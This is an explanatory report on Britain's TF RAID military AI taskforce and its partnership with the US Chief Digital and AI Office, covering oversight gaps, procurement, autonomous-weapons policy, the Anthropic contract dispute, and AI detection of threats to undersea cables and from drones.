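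The government also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational specialists, building on an ethics panel that has advised the ministry since 2021. Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, was to help set it up. The group could spot problems early, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it could stop a project.

The AI Security Institute could have a more practical role. In the June letter, the Ministry of Defence's leaders said they would work with it to "explore" ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier for any task. That would suit a partnership in which Britain imports American software. It is also very ambitious, because testing whether a model writes secure code reveals little about whether it can recognise a submarine. The leaders did not promise in the letter that the institute would approve models before the forces use them.

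Outside critics doubt that this is enough. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. A freedom of information request partly supports the concern about oversight, at least for office work. The ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI tells them themselves, as Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Errors in office documents are much less dangerous than errors in weapons, and the ministry may keep better records of AI in military equipment, but relying on a mistaken AI summary when setting policy can still do harm.

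### Doubts about procurement and delivery

The founders and investors Coulter (2026) interviewed for *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* were mainly worried about getting paid. Craig Beddis, who runs the British military simulation company Hadean, said contracts could take months or years to negotiate, and that it was "completely unsustainable" to expect small companies to keep offering free trials in the meantime. Hadean already sells to the US Department of War, and Beddis said start-ups like his had to "follow the money". If he is right, the US may find it easier than the UK to buy British technology.

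Andy Bloxham of the investment firm Foresight Group was more positive. He called TF RAID a credible attempt to work at the speed of software, but pointed out that it sat on top of a purchasing system "never designed for that pace". This seems the better criticism because it accounts for both TF RAID's special powers and their possible limits. The taskforce can speed up a trial, but a Command that wants to equip thousands of soldiers may have to use the ordinary purchasing system.

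The technology trade body techUK has similar concerns about the ministry as a whole. Its *Deftech and the DIP* says members reported that delays in appointing decision-makers were holding up contracts, and asks for funded programmes with "clear routes to market". TechUK still welcomed the money for TF RAID. Both its members and the founders have an interest in faster government spending.

The ministry largely accepts the diagnosis. In the June letter, its leaders said they would "look to create" a fast purchasing model that was easier for small British companies and avoided dependence on one supplier. Knighton's answer was TF RAID's freedom to sign contracts without the usual approvals. The Arondite deal shows the government can get money to a young company, and it lets the company keep the intellectual property it creates. But Arondite already had military customers, so the deal is a poor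 test of whether newcomers can win contracts.

Parliament's complaint was broader and began before TF RAID existed. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons found that the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". According to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by the campaign group Drone Wars, the government replied two months later by stressing agreement, treating the Lords' message of "proceed with caution" as a reflection of its own approach.

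MPs were concerned that the ministry was too slow. At a hearing in early 2024, the chair of a Commons defence sub-committee told ministry witnesses that evidence pointed to a "say-do gap" and asked how they measured progress, according to a transcript from UK Parliament. In *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the full House of Commons Defence Committee similarly found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality, and said the ministry too often treated AI as a novelty. The committee also said that complex purchasing rules and the difficulty of getting security clearance kept smaller companies out.

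The committee published the government's formal response in April 2025 as its *3rd Special Report*. TF RAID is a more substantial answer, because it has a budget and a short list of problems to solve. Knighton conceded much of the committee's case when he launched it. He said the forces' use of AI was still small in scale and partly experimental, and recalled a delegate at a defence conference in April who complained that speakers were calling for urgent action for the fourth year running. He said he was determined that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

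## The American office: the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) supplies data and AI software to the whole US Department of War, which has about three million military and civilian personnel. Its products range from chatbots for office staff to software that helps commanders run a battle. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, less than two months after the Prime Minister's Office named it as TF RAID's partner. The only official description of the partnership still uses the name "CDAO".

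### Origins, leadership and money

The department formed CDAO in late 2021 by merging several organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Putting data and AI under the same management made sense. A program that predicts engine failures, for instance, is useless if it cannot read the squadrons' maintenance records.

CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Emil Michael holds that post. Some analysts warned that the move could bury AI inside a larger organisation. Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting deputy head, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange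 2026* (2026) that having one technology chief let the office move faster. CDAO has kept some access to the department's leadership because its priority projects still report monthly to both the under secretary and the deputy secretary.

Cameron Stanley runs the office, and Mapes is his deputy. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, and before that was chief data officer for the department's intelligence branch, according to CDAO's *Leadership* page. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by late November Stanley and Mapes were the only two people listed on the office's website. Spokespeople would not say who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for commanders, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. TF RAID may know whom to call, but a British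 MP could not find out from the website which American official was responsible for the joint work.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, did not set a budget for CDAO in his AI strategy for 2026. He pointed to extra money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, and to a central reserve, on top of what the army, navy and air force already spend on AI. CDAO can also order any part of the department to release data to security-cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary.

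### The 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force and gave CDAO the job of providing the computing power, data and models. The strategy was one of three memos on technology that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

The strategy is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system does something its users did not intend. He told CDAO to get new models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive internal rules that delay projects, but it cannot waive laws. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's framework for programme managers, points out that Congress set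 its own binding requirements in the 2026 defence authorisation act.

Hegseth chose seven priority projects. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from TF RAID's four areas of work and from what British defence leaders said in June that they wanted. Neither government has said it will share any of the projects.

| Project | American aim | Possible use with Britain (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
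| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Joint trials of drone swarms |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack | Planning tools for British headquarters |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulation with AI | Simulated attacks on cables or bases |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, not years | Limited by the secrecy of the intelligence |
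| Project Grant | Replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Unclear, though the partnership also aims to deter |
| GenAI.mil | Leading American models for all personnel | British access to the same models |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building AI agents for office work | The method itself |

None of the seven is about protecting infrastructure, although the strategy also has a classified annex. The strategy mentions allies in one sentence, in which Hegseth promised to use their "access, capabilities, investments, and insights" for shared objectives. This gives CDAO a reason to work with TF RAID, but the sentence is mainly about what allies can offer the United States.

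Simulation would probably be the easiest of these to share. The two offices could invent a stretch of seabed, send a simulated ship across it with its anchor down, and see whose software detected it first. They would not need to reveal where their real sensors are or how well they work.

The Maven Smart System may be the most useful American product for TF RAID, although it is not on the list of seven. Palantir, an American software company, built it to combine intelligence and help commanders direct forces. TF RAID is working on similar intelligence fusion. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so some British officers may already have used it. Hegseth also told programme managers to buy AI systems that outside companies can connect to without the original contractor's help. If they do, British software such as Arondite's Cobalt would be easier to link to American systems.

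GenAI.mil is the project with the clearest results. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering describes it as a platform for putting generative AI, which produces text and images, into the daily work of all three million personnel. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to the news site Nextgov/FCW. That figure counts people who have tried the service, but does not measure how often they use it or whether it helps. Sharing it with Britain would take more than giving British staff accounts, because the models may have access to American documents that foreigners are not allowed to see.

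### Who runs autonomy and base defence

The partnership covers autonomy as well as AI, but other American organisations run much of the work on drones. In July 2026 Hegseth created the post of manager for the department's uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, which reports directly to the leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

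That was eight days after Downing Street named CDAO as the partner for both AI and autonomy. The new command was still being set up two months later, when its organisers issued a memo with deadlines for the work (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command decides what software American drones use, TF RAID will need a relationship with it too.

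A separate task force handles defence against drones, which is probably the closest American equivalent to the work Burnham described on threats from the air. Hegseth gave the task force a new directive in early October (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). He also wants to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, and issued a corrected version of his guidance on this the next month (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). CDAO could supply software that distinguishes drones from birds, but it would need the task force's help to connect that software to radars and interceptors at a base.

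### The "AI Force" and the new name

On 19 September, three days before Burnham's announcement, Trump said he would create an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the newest branch of the US military. A new branch could have taken over some of CDAO's staff and programmes. But creating one would need an act of Congress, and nobody knew what the force would do, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026).

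On 4 October Trump took a more modest step, announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) described it as a task force. It is probably the AI Force under another name. Its duties include dealing with critical infrastructure providers, consumers and technology companies, according to The News International's *'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). It may affect how American power companies protect themselves, but there is no sign that it has taken over military programmes or has any role in the partnership with Britain.

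CDAO's new name comes from a separate decision in September, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. Researchers usually keep that term for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and the office has not announced that it has such a system. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department promised that existing programmes and defence partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". That should include the work with TF RAID if the department regards it as an existing partnership, which is uncertain because officials had only just started it.

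### American rules on autonomous weapons

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A torpedo that waits in a channel and chooses which ship to attack meets this definition, but one that a sailor aims at a particular ship does not, even if it steers itself there.

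The directive does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most of them before development and again before the forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from these reviews. A system that protects a staffed base from a sudden or overwhelming attack can choose and shoot down incoming drones by itself, provided an operator supervises it and can stop it. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so an American drone that only watched a cable would not need this approval, however autonomous it was.

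The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more limited revision but noted that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Officials in the partnership will face the same disagreement if each side uses its own definition.

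Trump also required military AI to be reliable and controllable, and said commanders would remain accountable for how they use it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, described the memorandum's language on rights and privacy as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Understaffing may be as much of a problem as the rules. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to findings by Congress's audit agency reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Three people cannot look closely at many projects in a department of three million, especially when Hegseth wants new models in use within a month.

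### Suppliers' terms and the dispute with Anthropic

AI companies usually sell their models with a list of forbidden uses. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause, a company could not stop the military from using its model to plan a lawful air strike.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would not accept this without exceptions. CDAO had awarded it and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without a person, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. The department answered that it already had to obey the law, and that a private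 supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a phase-out period for the military. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the department's supply chain, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington issued an interim ruling refusing to suspend a designation that the department had made under a separate law.

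In June Trump turned much of the department's position into policy for all national security agencies. Under NSPM-11 they must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. A final judgment for Anthropic might stop the government from punishing the company, but might not oblige the department to buy from a supplier whose terms it rejects.

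Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot rely on software that a company might switch off during a battle. But a supplier often knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and its ban on a use can be a warning that the model does that task badly. The department can still find those weaknesses through testing, if it has enough testers and gives them time.

The "any lawful use" clause covers contracts with the Department of War. It would not automatically cover a British contract with the same company, so American and British officers working side by side could be using the same model under different terms.

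### How the American and British rules compare

The table uses the 2023 version of the American directive and the version of the British policy, JSP 936, that the Ministry of Defence published in 2024.

| Issue | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | None | None |
| Role of people | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Meaningful human control", suited to the situation |
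| Oversight | Senior reviews of most autonomous weapons | A responsible officer in each main defence organisation, who checks processes and reports yearly |
| Suppliers' limits on use | Contracts must permit any lawful use | No equivalent rule known |
| New models | In use within 30 days of release | No known deadline |
| Exemptions | A board can waive internal rules | TF RAID has exemptions for hiring and contracts, but the government says its AI must pass the usual checks |

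The British and American standards for weapons differ less than their wording may imply. Britain's term, "control", suggests that a person can intervene while the weapon is operating, whereas a commander could exercise "judgment", the American term, beforehand by deciding where and when to release it. But the British standard is flexible, and American officials may decide that a particular weapon needs constant supervision, so the two countries could easily approve the same system.

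The two offices differ more on speed. Hegseth explicitly accepted more risk from imperfect AI to get faster delivery, and gave officials a way to bypass internal rules, whereas TF RAID is supposed to pass the usual checks. If both offices keep to their instructions, the Americans will often have a model in service before the British have finished testing it.

The law differs too. Britain has joined treaties that the United States has not, including the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions and the 1977 protocol on protecting civilians in international wars. "Any lawful use" could therefore include uses of AI by American forces that would be unlawful for British ones.

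### A shared system with one forbidden use

Suppose TF RAID and CDAO build software to protect air bases from drones. It combines radar and camera data, decides which objects are drones, and ranks them by how dangerous they seem. In manual mode, a person approves each shot, while in automatic mode the software fires an interceptor as a person watches and can press a stop button. The American directive allows the automatic mode at a staffed base, but British officials decide that this mode gives people too little control near a town, where a mistake could bring down an air ambulance.

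The solution is fairly simple at a British base. The Ministry of Defence could take a version without the automatic mode, or have engineers lock it so that a tired operator cannot turn it on. British forces would still get the detection software, which is most of what Burnham promised. They would lose some speed, which could matter a great deal against 40 drones at once.

An American base in England is a harder case because American troops would be operating the system on British territory, above British houses. Britain would have good grounds to insist on manual mode there. The two governments would need to agree on this before an attack, because they would have no time to negotiate once a drone was seconds away.

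American forces might also use the automatic mode in another country, with software that British engineers helped train. This would not break British policy on what British forces do. A state can share legal responsibility if it knowingly helps another break international law, but a use that only British policy forbids does not break international law. Ministers might still have to explain to Parliament why a British project helped build something they considered too dangerous for their own forces.

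Britain already has a legal model for this kind of disagreement. The treaty on cluster munitions lets its members fight alongside countries that still use them. British forces may not use the weapons, or expressly ask an ally to use them when the choice of munitions is exclusively Britain's. A memorandum on shared AI could set a similar rule. Each country would list the functions it forbids and agree not to ask the other to perform them on its behalf.

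It would also have to cover updates. An American update could leave both modes in place but change how the software ranks targets, so that a slow drone near a fuel tank moved from fifth place to first. If British testers needed three months to check each version and a new one arrived every month, Britain would have to run older software than the United States or accept changes it had not tested.

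## How AI could detect threats at sea and in the air

The Prime Minister's Office did not say how the partnership would detect threats. Britain and its allies already use AI to look for suspicious ships, and the Royal Navy is buying a network to look for submarines. No known public source ties any of these systems to the partnership, but the systems show what detection involves and how much work remains after the software raises an alarm.

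### From a sensor to a warship

International rules require nearly all merchant ships above 300 gross tonnes on international voyages to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which transmits the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Receivers on the coast and on satellites pick up the signals. AIS is cheap and covers most of the world, but crews can switch the transponder off or make it transmit false details.

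Other sensors work without the crew's help. Coastal radar detects ships only as far as the horizon, usually a few tens of kilometres away. Radar satellites can find ships at night and through cloud, but one may take hours to return to the same patch of sea. Underwater microphones, or hydrophones, pick up the noise of engines and propellers. They are most important for finding submarines, which radar cannot detect once they dive. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles can carry hydrophones to places that have no fixed ones.

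Software then works out which signals come from the same vessel, a step called fusion. For example, a ship's transponder might give a position eight kilometres from a cable, while radar shows a vessel directly above the cable and nothing at the reported position. There may be two ships, one of which the radar has missed, or one ship sending a false position. A satellite image could show which explanation is right. Fusion produces a track, a record of one vessel's movements over time.

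The software compares each track with normal traffic and scores how unusual it is. A tanker that keeps to a regular route at 12 knots gets a low score. If it slows to five knots above a cable in good weather, the score rises because a dragging anchor slows a ship down, though an engine fault does too. NATO demonstrated a program of this type, Mainsail, in October 2024. It combines satellite images, sonar and data from underwater sensors, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Mainsail* (2025).

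A person then has to decide what to do. The commander of a Dutch minehunter in the Baltic told NATO (2025) that his crew look at passing ships, note anything odd and ask those on board a few questions. A radio call takes minutes. If the answers are unconvincing, divers or a remotely operated vehicle can inspect the cable, and a headquarters can send an aircraft or a warship, although a frigate may need a day to arrive.

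NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) tested most of this chain off the Danish island of Bornholm. Scientists dropped a heavy mooring weight in place of an anchor, and seabed sensors recorded it hitting the bottom. Mainsail combined the sound with ship-tracking data and raised an automatic alert, according to NATO CMRE's *NRV Alliance detects undersea threats in Baltic first*. The result is promising, but the drop was staged, and CMRE gave no false-alarm rate for sensors that may also react to fishing gear.

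### Why most alerts would be false

Sabotage is so rare that even a good detector will mostly flag innocent ships. In a hypothetical case, software follows 10,000 vessel tracks in a day, two of which belong to hostile ships. If it flags 95% of hostile ships and 1% of innocent ones, operators will get about 102 alerts on average, about 100 of them for innocent ships.

If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the day's alerts will take 34 hours, or just over four eight-hour shifts. A headquarters could staff that, and it is far less work than watching 10,000 ships by eye. The Royal Navy has fewer than 20 frigates and destroyers, too few to send one to every alert, so most of the checking has to happen at a desk.

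Trust is a harder problem than staffing. An operator who clears more than 50 innocent ships for every hostile one will come to expect an innocent explanation, and may take only ten seconds to dismiss a real threat. The supplier's accuracy figure would not help a buyer much, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.98% of ships correctly, compared with 99% for this detector. A buyer should ask how many hostile ships the software misses and how many alerts staff must check to find one.

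Engineers can reduce the false alarms by making the software stricter, which means missing more hostile ships, or by adding a second check, such as a satellite image of every flagged ship. In the table, the stricter detector catches 80% of hostile ships and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The second check clears 95% of the innocent ships it examines and keeps the flag on 90% of the hostile ones.

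| Method | Hostile ships flagged, of 2 | Innocent ships flagged | Alerts per hostile ship found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1.9 | 100 | 54 |
| Stricter detector | 1.6 | 10 | 7 |
| Original detector plus second check | 1.7 | 5 | 4 |

The second check performs best on these numbers only because its errors differ from those of the first. If both relied on the same transponder signal, one false position could make both wrong.

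A real system's measured catch rate would be less reliable than its false-alarm rate, because developers can count false alarms in a week of ordinary traffic but have very few confirmed attacks to test against. Those attacks also differ from one another. In footage from NATO (2025), CMRE's director, Eric Pouliquen, contrasted the apparent detonation at the Nord Stream gas pipelines with the later tearing of cables by a dragged anchor. A program trained only to recognise dragging anchors would probably have missed the explosives.

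### Nordic Warden

Britain leads the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a military partnership of ten northern European countries. The JEF's main AI tool for protecting cables, Nordic Warden, shares its name with a set of patrols, which makes the tool's record hard to follow. The JEF's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024) describes the June 2024 patrols, a month of activity by ships and aircraft between Norway's western approaches and the Baltic, run from the British headquarters at Northwood, near London. Crews went out to watch "Vessels of Interest" whose past or present behaviour looked suspicious (JEF, 2024).

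The British tried out the software that summer. The JEF activated it around the new year, after the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed on Christmas Day 2024. Navy Times' *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet* (2025) reported the launch in early January. The shadow fleet consists of hundreds of ships, many in poor repair, that Russia uses to evade sanctions and possibly to spy and commit sabotage.

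Nordic Warden uses AIS and other data to calculate the risk posed by each vessel that enters one of 22 areas, including parts of the English Channel, the North Sea and the Baltic. If a ship seems risky, the system follows it in real time and sends a warning to JEF members and NATO allies. Staff have also entered known shadow-fleet ships into the system in advance, according to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*.

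That last feature could greatly reduce false alarms. If both hostile ships in the invented example were on a watchlist of 200, the same detector would raise about four alerts from the list, half of them real. But this depends on the right ships being on the list. A saboteur could hire a ship with a clean record, and a crew that damages a cable through carelessness may never have done anything suspicious before.

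When the government announced the launch, it did not give the system's cost, number of alerts or error rate. Healey said the system could monitor large areas of sea with comparatively few resources. This is plausible, since computers cost much less than frigates, but nobody outside the government can check how well the system works. Al Carns, a defence minister, later told a parliamentary committee that Nordic Warden was used after the Estlink damage to increase presence and deterrence, according to a UK Parliament transcript. This suggests that the ships and aircraft mattered at least as much as the software.

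### Baltic Sentry

NATO started its own mission, Baltic Sentry, in January 2025 with frigates, patrol aircraft and a small fleet of naval drones, according to Meduza's *NATO launches Baltic Sea patrol mission to safeguard underwater infrastructure* (2025). The alliance's Maritime Command, also at Northwood, uses Mainsail to help direct them. Its staff use the tool every day, according to NATO CMRE's *Critical Undersea Infrastructure and Support to Operations*. In a 2025 sea trial, an AI program estimated the distances to several ships in real time using sound from a single hydrophone. If the program works outside trials, NATO could cover more sea with the few hydrophones it has.

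Cable and pipeline companies also send data to Maritime Command, where an AI system helps track ships and get military forces moving sooner, a senior NATO official said in a briefing reported by InternetUA on 2 December 2026. A company may know that its cable has failed before any patrol does, and the time of the failure narrows the suspects to ships that were above the cable at that moment. A NATO network for this kind of cooperation brought allies and operators together in Rostock, Germany, in October, according to NATO (2026).

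NATO has published more results than Britain has for Nordic Warden. In June 2026 its officials said that the response time to suspicious incidents had fallen from 17 hours to one, and that malicious sabotage had dropped significantly between January 2025 and January 2026 (Kohanets, in *NATO Says Baltic Sentry Helped Slash Russian Undersea Infrastructure Sabotage*). Commanders had earlier put the original response time at seven or eight hours, according to the news aggregator Particle's *NATO Says Baltic Sentry Has Stymied Baltic Sea Sabotage*. The two figures may measure different things, but the improvement is large either way. Mainsail cannot account for all of it, because a ship already on patrol nearby will arrive sooner whatever software its headquarters uses.

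The fall in sabotage is weaker evidence because there were only a handful of incidents before the mission, so a quiet year could be partly luck. In October 2025 a NATO official reported no malign damage since January but had no data to show whether suspicious behaviour had decreased, according to The Moscow Times (2025). On 31 December 2025, Finland seized the cargo ship Fitburg on suspicion of damaging a cable in the Gulf of Finland.

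In September 2026, Western officials said that NATO allies had thwarted a secret Russian exercise to practise disabling data cables (Euronews' *NATO allies successfully foil Russian undersea cable sabotage mission* (2026)). If their account is right, allied detection worked on that occasion, but Russia was still preparing for this kind of attack more than a year and a half into Baltic Sentry.

### Atlantic Bastion

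Nordic Warden tracks surface ships, as Mainsail mostly does. Atlantic Bastion is meant to find submarines from the Mid-Atlantic Ridge to the Norwegian Sea. When Healey unveiled the programme in December 2025, the Royal Navy (2025) said Atlantic Bastion would use AI to recognise underwater sounds.

The first phase, Atlantic Net, will monitor the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the UK, which Russian submarines from the Kola Peninsula pass through on their way to the Atlantic. If the network detects a submarine, it will alert British warships and aircraft, according to Forces News' *Atlantic Net*.

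The programme is to run some of its AI "at the edge", meaning on or near the sensors, as Janes reported. This suits underwater devices because data travels slowly between them. A vehicle that recognises a sound can send a one-line message with a bearing and a time instead of hours of recordings. People at a remote operations centre run by the navy will then study what the algorithms have selected, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025). False alarms, such as a whale mistaken for a submarine, could be expensive. A suspicious tanker's crew will usually answer the radio, but checking a possible submarine may take a patrol aircraft and dozens of sonobuoys.

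The company Ocean Infinity will own and operate the Atlantic Net equipment, while the navy will direct the work and receive the data. Steve Prest, a retired commodore, told Forces News that few navies contract out submarine detection. Captain Chris Hill, who directs the project for the navy, said Atlantic Net would add to crewed vessels and fixed sensors rather than replace them (Scott (2026), in *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner*). Buying a service should be quicker than designing a fleet, but it leaves unanswered questions about a crisis, such as who would replace a civilian company's drones if a Russian vessel started removing them.

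By December 2025 the ministry and industry had together put £14 million into testing and development that year. *UK takes further programme steps on 'Atlantic Bastion' ASW concept* (Willett, 2025) reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said £4 million of early contracts with 20 companies would lead to a £35 million investment within 12 months. The Royal Navy (2026) reported successful demonstrations with small firms in April. On 10 November Pollard announced the agreement with Ocean Infinity, which could lead to £90 million of investment. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) names NATO and the JEF as the allies that Atlantic Bastion will work alongside. It does not mention the partnership with the United States, which Burnham had announced only seven weeks earlier.

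The timetable has slipped. In April the aim was to start the "initial" service by the end of 2026. In November General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the navy, said it would start "within months", and Pollard said from the following year (Allison (2026), in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*). Forces News understands that the navy will declare a minimum capability in September 2027 and expand the network to three times its initial area by February 2028. If the minimum capability is the same as the "initial" service, it would be about nine months late. Until then Atlantic Net will have no operational results. Later phases of Atlantic Bastion would add uncrewed vessels owned by the navy.

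### Hidden ships and limited powers

Humpert (2026) reports in *Russia’s Arctic ‘Shadow Fleet’ Goes Digital as New Putin Decree Tightens Grip* that Russia's shadow fleet manipulates its AIS transponder signals to evade tracking. Software can easily detect a signal that vanishes for three hours, but the cause is harder to determine. The receiver may have been out of range, and jamming of satellite navigation can make an innocent ship appear miles from its true position. Operators who investigate every gap will get too many false alarms to handle, but they will miss ships that are hiding if they ignore the gaps. Radar can help, but mostly near the coast.

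There is even less information from the seabed. Hans Liwång of the Swedish Defence University thinks tools like Mainsail may help with events on the surface, such as collisions, but says they have very little data on what happens at the bottom (Min, 2025, *New NATO AI tool can flag vessels behaving suspiciously*). He also says countries may not legally place military sensors outside their national waters. Britain and the United States have usually interpreted navies' rights there more broadly, and Atlantic Net would be of little use if it stopped at the edge of British territorial waters.

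Even perfect detection would not have resolved the case of the Eagle S, because the dispute in court was over jurisdiction. The tanker, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres on 25 December 2024 and damaged the Estlink 2 power cable and four telecommunications cables. Finnish authorities identified and boarded the ship and charged members of its crew. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial waters, according to *The Nordic-Baltic Eight* (2026), a policy brief. Nearly a year later an appeal court ordered the case reopened. If that ruling survives any appeal to the Supreme Court, countries may be able to prosecute more people for damage in international waters (The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*).

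Prosecutors may also have to show what the crew knew, which they cannot establish from the ship's track alone. A fast alert could help, because if an operator radios the captain that the anchor seems to be down and the ship carries on for another two hours, the crew will find it much harder to claim they didn't know.

Foreign ships also have strong legal protection on the high seas. Normally only the country where a ship is registered can authorise a boarding, except in cases such as piracy or a ship without a nationality. Warships and government vessels such as the Yantar have immunity, so the Royal Navy can follow them but not search them. The European Union gave its Mediterranean naval mission a shadow-fleet task in October 2026 but no new power of inspection, according to Großwald's *EU Extends Operation IRINI to March 2029* (2026).

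Governments have found some room to act. A NATO official told Kohanets's outlet in June that allied countries had carried out 12 boardings in the past year under their national authorities. The official also said that Russia now had to escort its shadow-fleet tankers, which strained its surface fleet. Escorts also make boarding far more dangerous, so an alert about an escorted tanker may lead only to a British frigate following it.

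Britain is preparing tougher penalties for shipowners whose negligence damages cables. A committee of MPs and peers wants the government to physically intercept and prosecute more suspicious vessels, and to own a cable repair ship by 2030, according to Computer Weekly. Liwång puts less weight on catching ships. He argues that the main protection is having other routes, so that a broken cable causes little disruption. This is convincing for internet traffic, which can switch to another cable in moments, but spare gas pipelines are far more expensive than spare cables.

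All this limits how much detection can deter attacks. CMRE hopes Mainsail will take away an attacker's "plausible deniability", which could deter a government that wants to damage a cable without being blamed. Losing deniability would matter much less in a war, when Russia might not mind being identified.

### Small drones near airports and bases

Defenders against drones use a similar chain but have far less time. Radar can detect a small drone, but at a distance the drone looks much like a bird. Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and sometimes locate the pilot, but a drone on a pre-programmed route may not transmit anything. Cameras can confirm what the object is at close range in clear weather. AI can combine these signals with the object's movement to assess whether it is a drone. Someone then has to decide whether to close a runway, send police to find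 the pilot, jam the drone or shoot it down.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers two kilometres in 100 seconds, so an operator cannot spend 20 minutes checking an alert. Either the software has to be more reliable than a ship-tracking system, or the operator has to accept more mistakes. At an airport, a missed drone could hit an airliner, while a false alarm about a gull could strand thousands of passengers. Jamming a drone can interfere with other radio equipment, and shooting one down can endanger people and property below.

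In December 2018, reports of drones closed Gatwick Airport's runway for much of two days and disrupted about 1,000 flights. The police later considered 109 of the sightings credible, but they never identified a pilot, and there is no confirmed photograph of a drone. Reliable sensor records might have helped the police catch the culprit or shown that the runway could reopen.

Since January 2026 Britain has required many newer drones to broadcast their identity and position, roughly as ships do through AIS. The broadcasts will help the police tell careless hobbyists from everyone else, but they have the same weakness as AIS, because a hostile pilot can use a drone that does not transmit.

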